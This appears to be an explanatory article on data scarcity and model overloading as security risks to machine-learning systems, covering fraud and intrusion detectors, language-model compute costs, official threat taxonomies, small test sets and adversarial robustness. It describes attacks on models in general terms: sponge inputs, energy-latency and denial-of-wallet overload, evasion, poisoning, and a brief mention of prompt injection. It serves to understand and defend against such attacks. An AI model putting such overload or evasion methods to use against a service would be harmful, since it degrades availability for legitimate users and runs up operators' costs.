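# Data scarcity and model overloading as risks to machine-learning systems

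## What are data scarcity and model overloading, and why do they count as security risks?

Data scarcity and model overloading can each stop a machine-learning system from doing its job. Such a system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Data scarcity means the system had too few examples of something it must handle, and model overloading means it receives more work, or more demanding work, than it can finish in time. Both can happen without anyone breaking in, and a person who wants to do harm can exploit either one.

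A hypothetical bank screens card payments with a fraud detector trained on a million past payments. Only 200 of them were fraudulent, and just three of those involved refunds to a gift card. A detector that approved every payment would have been right on 99.98% of these records, so the bank would get little warning from a high accuracy figure that its detector misses fraud. When a gang starts using gift-card refunds to commit fraud, the detector lets nearly all of them through.

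The bank responds by adding a language model that reads the merchant's correspondence whenever a payment looks doubtful. The model can read 50 ordinary cases a second, and about 40 arrive. One morning, cases still arrive at 40 a second, but they have long attachments and take 50% longer to read, so the model gets through only 33 a second. After ten minutes, 4,000 cases are waiting and a new one waits two minutes, far longer than a shop's card terminal allows. The queue would be the same whether the gang or honest merchants sent the attachments. The bank must either refuse good customers or approve payments unread, which would help the gang.

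### Training, inference and three security properties

A model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the model on examples (here, past payments labeled "honest" or "fraudulent"), measures the error with a formula called the loss function, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The loss is usually an average over all the examples, so three gift-card cases in a million barely affect the result.

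Inference is running the trained model on an input to get an output. The bank trains the model once, plus any retraining, and runs inference for every payment. A shortage of examples affects the model's parameters during training, but nobody notices the effect until inference. Overload, as the term is used here, happens at inference.

Security specialists traditionally protect three properties. Confidentiality means only the right people can read the bank's data. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the data or the decisions. Availability means authorised users can get a usable answer when they need it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers' goals along the same lines, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. It defines an availability breakdown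 as deliberate interference that keeps other users from "timely and reliable access" to a system. It also counts some attacks on training data as availability attacks, because a model can reply promptly and still be of no use.

### What a request costs a language model

A language model is much easier to overload than a conventional fraud detector because its computation varies from request to request, whereas the detector does roughly the same arithmetic for every payment.

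The model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Its work on a request has two phases. In the prefill phase it reads the whole prompt, handling the tokens in parallel. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each token "attends" to the tokens before it: the model compares the token with every earlier one and mixes in information from those that match. A prompt of *n* tokens requires about *n*²/2 such comparisons in each full attention layer, so doubling the prompt roughly quadruples this part of the work. (The rest grows in proportion to length, and some designs limit the comparisons to save effort.)

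In the decode phase, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the last, so the operator cannot speed up a single answer by spreading its tokens over more machines. At 20 milliseconds a token, a reply of 300 tokens takes six seconds and one of 10,000 takes more than three minutes. The operator rarely knows the length beforehand, because the model continues until it generates an end marker or reaches a cap. Reasoning models add to the uncertainty because they first generate a reasoning trace, intermediate text that can be many times longer than the final answer.

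To avoid repeating the comparisons from scratch at each step, the server stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token so far. This store is the key-value cache, and each request has its own. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where a head is one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte, for each token. A server with 330 gigabytes free for caches can then hold about a thousand requests of 1,000 tokens, or ten requests of 100,000.

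### The two definitions

Data scarcity means having too few training examples for the task a model must do, either overall or for a particular class, group, language or situation. The number needed depends on the task. Two hundred examples of fraud might be enough for a detector that only has to catch one crude, repetitive trick, but far too few for one that must recognise fifty.

Model overloading is giving a model more input, or input that takes more computation, than it can handle in the time, memory or budget available, by accident or on purpose. If λ requests arrive each second and each takes *c* seconds of processing on average, *m* servers can keep up only while λ*c* is less than *m*. The bank has one server, and on an ordinary day its load is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8. The long attachments raise it to 40 × 0.03 = 1.2, and the queue grows while the load stays above 1.

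An attacker can overload a model by sending more requests or by sending requests that each use more compute. The useful measure of the second is the compute ratio, which is the compute used by an attack request divided by the compute used by an average legitimate one. If a fraction *p* of a fixed number of requests has compute ratio *r*, total load is multiplied by 1 + *p*(*r* − 1). For example, if one request in a hundred has a ratio of 100, total load nearly doubles.

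Overload causes denial of service when it makes a system unavailable or too slow for its legitimate users. A company that automatically rents extra machines may see no slowdown but get a larger bill. Security specialists use the term "denial of wallet" for running up a victim's usage-based charges while the service stays up. Both outcomes can occur without an attacker. In an account by the security company ReversingLabs, Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security describes how one request to an AI agent, a model that can call tools and act over many steps, can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations. An attacker can cause this, but so can an agent stuck in a loop.

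Scarcity is a condition of the system, while overload is an event that happens to it. Both fit the definition of risk that Vassilev and colleagues adopt, which is a combination of how much a potential circumstance or event threatens something and how severe the outcome would be. Because scarcity lasts from one training run to the next, the bank can check for it when it isn't busy by counting its examples and testing the detector on rare cases. An overload sometimes ends within minutes, and the bank has to deal with it while customers wait.

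A large dataset can still lack the examples a task needs. Suppose a bank has ten million payments on file but none from customers in a country it has just entered. Its data is scarce because the task now includes those customers and the bank has no examples of their payments. Ten million more payments from the old countries would not fill this gap. If the bank had never entered the new country, the same file would have had no such gap.

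A single request that occupies a server for several minutes does not necessarily overload it. If a bank runs an overnight review of old accounts and has set aside the time and money for it, nothing is overloaded. If the same request holds up card payments that need an answer within seconds, it is an overload, even though only one request caused it. A server usually processes many requests together, so one long request takes up a slot and a share of the cache memory, and problems arise when the slots or the memory run out.

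### Four problems that are easy to confuse with them

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. The bank can have scarcity without shift. If gift-card frauds make up three payments in a million in both the old records and today's traffic, there is no shift, but the detector has still been trained on too few of them. Shift can also affect a detector trained on thousands of examples of a fraud if the thieves change their habits. The bank then has few examples of the new habit, so shift often causes scarcity. The bank has both problems in the country it has newly entered.

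Data scarcity is a lack of examples, and it is usually unintentional. It differs from data poisoning, which is deliberate and can affect even an enormous dataset. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes a poisoning attacker as someone who alters data or a model to change the algorithm's behaviour in a chosen direction, for instance by labelling masses of dog pictures as cats.

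In what ENISA calls evasion, an attacker tries to cause wrong answers by looking for small changes to an input that produce a large change in the output. This can succeed without slowing the model or raising its running cost, whereas an overload can succeed even if every answer is correct, provided that the answers come too late or cost too much. A sponge example is an input built to make a model use far more energy or time than a normal one. It exploits steps in which the amount of computation depends on the input.

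Network-level flooding targets the connection or the web server, whether or not there is a model behind it. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic at once. ENISA (2026) attributes 51.3% of the activity it recorded against EU member states and EU-based organisations in 2025 to DDoS, but that figure covers attacks on all kinds of online services and doesn't measure how often models are attacked. Model overloading can take only a few well-formed requests, which a network filter has no reason to drop. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the underlying flaw as "asymmetric" because the adversary makes a product consume excessive resources without investing equivalent work. A flood of ordinary prompts falls between network-level flooding and model overloading, and counts as model overloading once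 the prompts reach the model and use up its capacity.

### Where the official classifications put them

ENISA's 2021 list, which pairs threats with the vulnerabilities that let them succeed, classes data scarcity as a vulnerability and overload as a threat. This matches the distinction between a condition and an event. The list includes "lack of data for increasing robustness to poisoning" as a vulnerability under the threat of poisoning, but whether small datasets are easier to poison is a question for experiments. It describes overload as denial of service due to "inconsistent data or a sponge example", and the vulnerability it pairs with this threat is the use of uncontrolled data. Inconsistent data here means input in a format that the model cannot handle.

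ENISA's category of failure or malfunction excludes an algorithm that is merely not accurate enough for real-world conditions. This exclusion is sensible for a system that recommends films, but harder to defend for a fraud detector or a malware scanner, where an adversary chooses the model's inputs. For such systems, a gap in the data is a security weakness even when the only symptom is poor accuracy. The gang in the example can find the kind of fraud of which the bank has three examples by trial and error, and then commit it without doctoring the training data or crafting special inputs.

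ENISA's later paper on frontier AI (ENISA, 2026) gives recommendations for facing machine-speed threats and does not update the 2021 list.

NIST's taxonomy has a similar boundary. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design flaws can cause inaccuracy without any attacker, but place such flaws outside their scope, so ordinary data scarcity has no entry. Overload is listed in the part on predictive models, under availability breakdown, as the "energy-latency attack". The attacker needs only query access, the ability to send inputs and receive outputs, which every customer of a public service has. For generative models, the index of availability attacks lists data poisoning and two forms of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions the model is supposed to follow. The March 2025 edition was still current in December 2026.

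In *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, describes the risk of an application letting users run excessive and uncontrolled inference. The entry expanded an earlier one on denial of service, as the security company Tenable explains in *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. It now covers denial of wallet, floods of inputs of varying length, and unusually demanding queries. It also covers copying a model through mass querying, which breaches confidentiality without overloading the model. OWASP groups copying with overloading because the same missing limit on use allows both. The category is therefore wider than model overloading, and OWASP's list has no separate entry for data scarcity.

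OWASP (2026) released a newer edition on 3 August 2026, in which unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security firm's comparison of the two editions, calls this the biggest climb on the list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from another security firm, reports that the emphasis has moved from denial of service to cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can trigger expensive computation at negligible cost. It adds that reasoning models and tool-using agents multiply the expense of a single input.

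The ranking gives three-quarters of its weight to a vote among practitioners and the rest to a set of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These databases mainly collect product flaws, so they would probably not include a service that failed under ordinary demand. Sixth place therefore reflects expert judgement partly checked against recorded incidents, and is a poor guide to how often models are overloaded.

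## How does too little training data make a model unreliable?

Many different rules can fit a small sample equally well. If a model has only 50 training examples, thousands of rules may label all 50 correctly, and there is no further data to help the training algorithm choose among them. Most of those rules will make mistakes on new cases. A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training sample along with the real pattern. The usual measure of overfitting is the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's error on new data and its error on its training data.

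### How error falls with more examples

Suppose a bank chooses its fraud rule from a fixed list of |H| candidates and keeps one that makes no mistakes on *m* random training examples. Call a rule bad if its true error rate is above ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and gets all *m* right with a probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). The chance that any bad rule on the list survives is therefore at most |H|e^(−ε*m*). Setting this chance equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

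ε = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

*A Modular Theory of Feature Learning* (2016) includes the standard result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with no training errors has a true error rate of at most ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m, where N is the number of candidate rules and m is the number of training examples. For about a million rules (N = 2^20) and a δ of 5%, the numerator is 13.9 + 3.0 = 16.9. We can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 8.4% with 200 examples, or about 0.84% with 2,000.

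*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, attributes the ln |H| term to searching through the list, since a longer list makes it more likely that a bad rule fits the examples by luck. The bank needs more data when no rule is perfect, for instance because some labels are wrong. It then has to estimate error rates instead of just ruling out bad rules, and the limit on the gap between estimated and true error rates shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. This limit is √((ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2*m*)), or 21 percentage points with 200 examples and 6.6 with 2,000.

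These limits are far too pessimistic for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln |H| is about 22 million and the formula guarantees nothing until the bank has more examples than that. Real networks often do well with far fewer. The calculation explains why too little data makes a model unreliable, but developers have to measure how much data a task needs by training on increasingly large subsets and plotting the error at each size, called a learning curve.

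Learning curves tend to fall quickly at first and then slowly, and *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) attributes this pattern to rare situations. If a model learns each situation from a single example and 1,000 situations are equally common, the share of new cases still unfamiliar after *D* examples is about e^(−*D*/1000), or 0.7% after 5,000 examples and 0.005% after 10,000. Progress is much slower if a few situations are common and most are rare. For example, when the *k*-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*², doubling the data removes less than a third of the unfamiliar cases.

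A model's performance can seem to level off as training data is added, then improve again with more data. *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy* reports results from models trained on random subsets of 3,301 three-dimensional retinal scans and tested on an outside dataset. With 1,087 scans, the model reached an AUC of 0.85, meaning it would rank a random diseased eye above a random healthy one 85% of the time. Performance seemed to level off there, but training on the full set brought further significant gains. Most studies of such scans use only dozens to hundreds of scans.

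In *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets*, Sgarro, Mendikowski and colleagues (2026) measured how the generalisation gap changed with the amount of training data. They trained 39 small image-recognition networks on each of four medical datasets of 2,750 to 5,856 images, using seven fractions of the training data, from 5% to 100%, and training each network five times at each fraction. They tested all 5,460 runs on a fixed fifth of the relevant dataset. The gap was unstable below 20% of the training data and comparatively stable between 60% and 80%. The networks' ranking on a reduced sample did not reliably predict their ranking on the full one, so a developer who picks a design using a small pilot sample may pick the wrong one.

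Sgarro and colleagues also warn that using more than 80% of the data can be counterproductive, because some networks scored over two points higher when trained on part of the data than on all of it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they compared the full-data score with the best of all seven average scores. These averages are noisy, so the best one will tend to be higher than the full-data score by luck. They also split the data by image rather than by patient, so the same patient may appear in both the training and test sets, and the true gaps are probably wider than reported.

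Still, more data can make a model worse. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, describes "peaking", in which error falls, climbs to a peak and falls again as the sample grows. Theorists have proved that this happens to the Fisher classifier, a simple linear method whose error peaks when the number of examples equals the number of input features.

### Rare classes behind a good average

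All these limits and curves describe average error, which can be low even when a model fails on a rare class, as happened with the bank's fraud detector. Intrusion detection, the automated search for attacks in network traffic, has clear examples of this problem because most traffic is harmless.

*ST-GAT* (2026) presents an attack detector tested on a public benchmark of simulated company traffic. Of its 1,855 test windows (each a run of 20 network connections), 1,367, or 73.7%, are harmless. The two rarest attack classes in the test set have three and nine windows. The developers dropped four other attack classes, including SQL injection, because they had too few examples to split across training, validation and testing. The published scores therefore don't measure how well the detector catches those attacks, which a real network would still face.

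Researchers often replace accuracy with a score that weighs all classes equally, such as macro-F1, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines recall, the share of true cases that a model catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and a low value of either lowers it. In *Intrusion Detection in Internet of Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2025), two neural networks trained on 2,500 examples made only four and five errors on 1,071 test cases, for accuracies of 99.63% and 99.53%, but their macro-F1 scores were 0.61 and 0.30.

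Macro-F1, too, can be unreliable, because it depends on a handful of cases. Some attack classes in the vehicle study have a single test case. In *ST-GAT*, missing one of the three windows in the rarest class lowers that class's F1 from 1.0 to 0.8 and the average over ten classes by two points. The study's preferred method for rare classes, which gives errors on them more weight in training, beat a resampling method by 2.3 points (96.65% against 94.37%). Missing one window from the rarest class in every run would account for most of that lead.

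*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) reports a larger comparison, which used 100,000 connections from another public dataset and repeated every measurement with ten random seeds. The best single model and a majority vote of several models both had an accuracy of 99.5%. On attack classes that each made up less than 5% of the traffic, the single model caught 75% of attacks on average and the vote caught 59%. Anyone comparing the two by accuracy alone would have missed this difference.

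### Shortcuts

A model can also get the right answers by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Small samples produce shortcuts by chance. A random yes/no feature matches the labels of ten cases with probability 1/1,024, so among 5,000 irrelevant features, about five will match all ten labels. With 20 cases, the expected number drops to 0.005.

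More examples remove these chance matches, but not shortcuts that come from how the data was collected. Yan, Lang and Li (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection*, searched two widely used traffic datasets for such shortcuts. In one, a search for three consecutive packets of 60, 182 and 60 bytes finds 88.57% of the botnet traffic, and 93.34% of its alarms are correct. A single lost packet would break the pattern. In the other dataset, the capture software recorded different link-layer protocols for harmful and harmless traffic, a difference unrelated to the attacks.

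Yan and colleagues tested how much a published detector, LUCID, depended on such cues. Its F1 was 94.89% but fell below 50% when they altered or removed the fragile features. They also trained a network on just 1% of the second dataset, and it still reached an F1 of about 93%. The other 99% was mostly redundant, so despite its size the dataset contains little useful data for a detector that has to work on other networks.

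Models trained on data from intrusion-detection test beds can learn shortcuts. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists fixed device addresses that identify the attacking machines, attacks recorded in separate time slots, and random splits that put parts of one recording session into both training and test data. A model that has learned any of these shortcuts will pass a test drawn from the same recordings, but testing it on a different network can expose the problem. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) ran this kind of test on a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The model scored 95.08% on one dataset and 99.79% on another when trained and tested on the same dataset, but below 40% when trained on either and tested on the other.

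*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with the same pattern, in which four classifiers fell from near-perfect accuracy to chance level on variants of their dataset. Drops like these can't all be blamed on shortcuts, since the networks also differ in their devices and attacks. Whatever the cause, an operator could not have used the score from the original dataset to predict performance on the new network.

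### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even without a misleading feature to exploit, the training data may not determine how a model should behave. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The result depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the examples. These models may behave very differently in use, but the usual test on held-out data does not reveal the difference.

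Researchers trained a standard image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A model's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of how well it would do on damaged ones compared with the other models.

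D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions trained with different random seeds performed alike on the usual test images but varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The new-camera test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the usual test, but they calculated that the smaller sample did not easily explain the extra variation (*p* = 0.007). The evidence from their skin-condition model was weaker. Accuracy varied more between versions within some skin types, but chance could explain this for most types, and they called these results exploratory.

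Underspecification is related to data scarcity, but a bigger dataset does not always fix it. The training data lack examples that would separate a good rule from a bad one, such as photographs from a new camera. Some image classifiers in experiments from 2020 had first trained on about 300 million images, and their results still varied more on damaged images than on ordinary ones.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical-image models on datasets of 546 to 223,414 training images. For each combination of dataset and model design, they trained 50 versions that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The diagnosis depended on the version for 1.2% of samples with one blood-cell model and for 50% with one breast-ultrasound model.

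Those two tasks differed in more than dataset size, so the study doesn't show how much of the instability came from scarcity. On the ultrasound images, a larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and the share of patients with a stable diagnosis by 12.8 points. It changed neither by much on the X-rays.

Lockfisch and colleagues also asked whether a hospital could simply choose the best version. Accuracy differed by up to 16% between versions of the same model, but statistical tests could distinguish only two of the models in the main experiments from the best of their group. A high score on the validation data was also a poor predictor of a high score on the test data. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that if two runs of the same method can differ significantly, a published claim that one method beats another needs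 stronger evidence than the usual test requires.

### The test set is small too

A gap of 16% can go undetected because testing suffers from the same shortage of data as training. Developers usually test the model on examples set aside from the same small collection, which also include few rare cases, so the test can miss errors that the shortage caused.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 test cases right. If the cases are independent, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 84% to 96%. A second model that scores 85% on another 100 cases could still be the better one.

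For rare classes, the intervals are often too wide to be of much use. If a detector catches 8 of 10 fraudulent payments, its true rate has a range of 49% to 94% under the Wilson method, a standard formula that works better than the simple one for small counts. The detector may therefore catch nearly all fraud or miss half of it. An exact method gives 44% to 97%. When a class has only three test cases, as the rarest one in *ST-GAT* does, catching all three is still compatible with a true rate of 29%.

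A system can pass many trials without a failure and still be unreliable. If it fails with probability *p*, the probability that it passes 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^300. That falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a failure rate of 1% remains plausible after 300 clean trials. In general, *n* trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. This is the formula for training error again, applied to a list of one rule, since ln 1 is zero and ln 20 is about 3. A bank that wants to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean trials.

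Published medical studies often have small test sets. In *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors*, the test set had 50 patients, 12 of them with malignant tumours. The model detected 11 of the 12, a sensitivity of 91.7% with an exact confidence interval of 61.5% to 99.8%. The study notes this wide interval, so it presents its results as estimates and makes no formal claim of superiority. Few papers are so explicit about this uncertainty. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI* reviewed 22 studies of lung nodules, whose median test set had about 90 nodules. Only nine of the studies tested their models on outside data, and the review warns that the pooled results are optimistic.

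The bank in the earlier example had 200 frauds in a million payments. To measure a catch rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, it needs about 246 fraudulent test cases, which means labelling about 1.2 million payments and keeping those frauds out of training. For gift-card refunds, at three frauds in a million, it would need to label 82 million.

These intervals account only for random variation in sampling. They assume that the test cases are independent of the training data and resemble the cases the model will be used on, so they do not cover errors from shortcuts or from leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. *ST-GAT* summarises a comparison of six classifiers in which leakage during data preparation raised accuracy by 1.5% to 4.0%. An increase of that size could account for the entire difference between two methods on a small test set.

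### Do the largest models run short of text?

Data can run short even for language models, which train on trillions of tokens, because developers have increased training data much faster than people write. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computation spent on pretraining, the main phase of training on general text, grows fourfold.

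*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) is the best-known forecast of when demand for training text will exceed the supply. It estimates that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It then lowers that figure, because only 10% to 40% of web text remains useful after duplicates and poor material are removed, and raises it, because developers can train on the same text more than once. Epoch AI, the research group behind the study, puts this "effective stock" at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

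The largest known training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If that trend continued, one training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. The date moves about a year earlier if developers train models on five times more tokens per parameter than is optimal for training compute, which they often do to get smaller models that are cheaper to run.

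The forecast has already changed once. Fortune (2024) reported that in the first version, high-quality text would run out by 2026, and that the changes since then included better use of existing data, such as repeated training on it. Villalobos and colleagues think other sources, such as text generated by models, will probably fill the gap when the stock is fully used, and they do not predict that progress will stop.

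By December 2026 the forecast period had begun, but outsiders can't tell how much of the stock of data the leading companies have used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold their dataset sizes. According to a commentary by Data Stewards, the same report repeats the range of 2026 to 2032 in discussing fears of "peak data".

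The early end of the range may also have been too early. The forecast assumes that training runs keep growing, and reaching the limit would take about 5 × 10^28 operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a pause in that growth and attributes it to a shortage of specialised chips and to cheaper ways of improving models. It cites an estimate that a run of 10^27 operations, a fiftieth of the forecast's figure, would occupy at least 200,000 of those chips.

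### What repeating the data does

When developers run short of new text, they can train on the old text again. Each complete pass is an epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that repetition helps, with diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that, in their results, training for about four epochs works almost as well as training on fresh text, while useful gains continue to roughly 16 epochs and stop at about 40.

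In later experiments, too much repetition made models worse. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. With the usual training settings, loss on new text fell over the first epochs and then rose as the models overfitted. Larger models also overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Much of the harm came from the training settings. Kim and colleagues raised weight decay, a penalty that discourages complex fits by pulling parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Loss then fell steadily as models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered it further. They estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination, even with infinite computation. This figure is a projection, made by extending fitted curves to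 infinitely many, infinitely large models.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements so far, comparing each training run on repeated text with runs of the same model on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended up worse than a single pass over the same text.

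In experiments with language models, most of the penalty for repeating training text could be predicted by multiplying the number of extra epochs by the number of parameters and dividing by the number of different tokens. The penalty grows slightly faster than this quantity, so with the same model and number of epochs, having a tenth of the text makes the penalty about 12 times as large. A large model therefore gains less from repeating a small corpus. On a fixed amount of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. Repeating the same block of text several times in a row did more damage than spreading the repeats out. All these models are much smaller than commercial ones, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

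### Rare languages and specialised fields

A total of 300 trillion tokens can still include too little data in particular areas. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) names text in languages other than English, medical and mathematical writing, and high-quality code as areas where data is already acutely scarce. If a model trains on 15 trillion tokens and 0.001% of them are in one small language, it has only 150 million tokens of that language, fewer than Kim and colleagues used in an experiment meant to imitate severe shortage.

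Repetition offers limited help here because the developer of a large general model has many parameters and very little text in the language, the combination that Chai and Xiong found most harmful. Good text in another language can partly replace the missing text, as it did in experiments on bilingual models cited in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. Such text can supply facts and general patterns of reasoning, but not the words and grammar specific to the target language.

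Some specialised data, such as banks' fraud records and most hospital scans, is kept private and never reaches the public web, so forecasts for public text don't apply to it. A shortage may also go unnoticed, because a developer with little training text in a language will usually have little text for testing too.

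## Does too little training data make a model easier to attack?

A model trained on too few examples makes more mistakes, and an attacker can search for them. The shortage might also make the model easier to fool with slightly altered inputs, easier to corrupt during training, more likely to leak its training data, or less likely to refuse a harmful request. The usual view about corruption during training is the one that recent experiments have challenged most.

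### Resisting altered inputs

An adversarial example is the slightly altered input used in an evasion attack. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test cases it still gets right under the worst alteration within a set limit, such as a change of up to 3% in each pixel of an image. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that high robust accuracy can require far more data than high ordinary accuracy.

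The proof uses an artificial problem with two equally common classes. Each example is a list of *d* numbers. The average example is θ in one class and −θ in the other, and the entries of θ have a typical size of 1. Individual examples vary around these averages with Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation σ can be as large as a constant times *d*^(1/4). A learner can take one training example *x* with its label *y* (+1 or −1), store *w* = *yx*, and classify a new example by multiplying its entries by those of *w* and taking the sign of the sum. With high probability, this rule is wrong at most 1% of the time.

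Suppose *d* is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. A single number is weak evidence of the class because the noise is five times as large as the signal, but the evidence accumulates over 10,000 numbers. For a new case from the positive class, the sum averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it almost never falls below zero.

If an attacker can change each number by up to ε, the best attack moves every number in whichever direction lowers the sum. This reduces the sum by ε times the total absolute value of the entries of *w*. Those entries are mostly noise and have an average absolute value of about 4, so changes of only 0.25 lower the sum by about 10,000. That cancels the margin, and the rule is then wrong about half the time.

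Averaging several training examples reduces the noise in *w* without reducing the signal. Three examples are enough here to bring the error under attack below 1%. In general, the number needed grows roughly as ε²√*d*, so for the same ε, a problem with 100 times as many dimensions needs about ten times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√*d*/log *d* examples, the expected error under attack is at least (1 − 1/*d*)/2, which is close to random guessing. The learner's best estimates of the two class averages are then so close to zero that the attacker can shift both classes to the same point.

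The lower bound assumes Gaussian classes, σ on the order of *d*^(1/4), a randomly drawn θ, and an attacker who can change every number. It leaves the constants unspecified, so a developer can't use it to calculate how many images a real classifier needs.

The result also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second problem in which every number is +1 or −1. Rounding each number to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. Networks with a rounding step also needed much less data to become robust on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white. Rounding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. There, a network trained to resist attacks fitted its training images almost perfectly but got only 47% of attacked test images right.

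Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a problem with a much wider gap. The label is an arbitrary function of many +1 or −1 features, and one extra feature, tiny in magnitude, also reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can use that extra feature alone and always be right. An attacker can erase it with a tiny change to the input, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function, which takes a number of examples exponential in the number of features. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but with less data no learner does noticeably better than chance on average under this attack.

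Two proofs from 2026 seem to support the opposite view. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) shows that the data needed for robust learning grows only in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of rules is. Its main result assumes that the family contains a rule the attacker can never fool. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that even without this assumption, robustness raises the worst-case data requirement by no more than a constant factor.

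These proofs are compatible with the earlier ones because a worst-case bound must also cover data that is hard to learn without an attacker. Simple linear rules in 10,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of 10,000, so even without an attacker the worst case requires at least on the order of 10,000 examples. The Gaussian problem is unusually easy because one example is enough without an attacker, but more are needed with one. Learning with so little data can also take a lot of computation. Both methods train many robust models on random parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote, and Montasser proved that for some families the number of training runs must grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

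Results on real images are consistent with the view that robustness needs more examples. Prach and Lampert trained networks with mathematically guaranteed robustness on subsets of CIFAR-10, keeping total computation equal. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of guaranteed robust accuracy, while extra computation alone helped much less. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that much of the additional data can be unlabelled. However, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) shows that the difference between robust and ordinary models' errors on new data sometimes grows with the training set.

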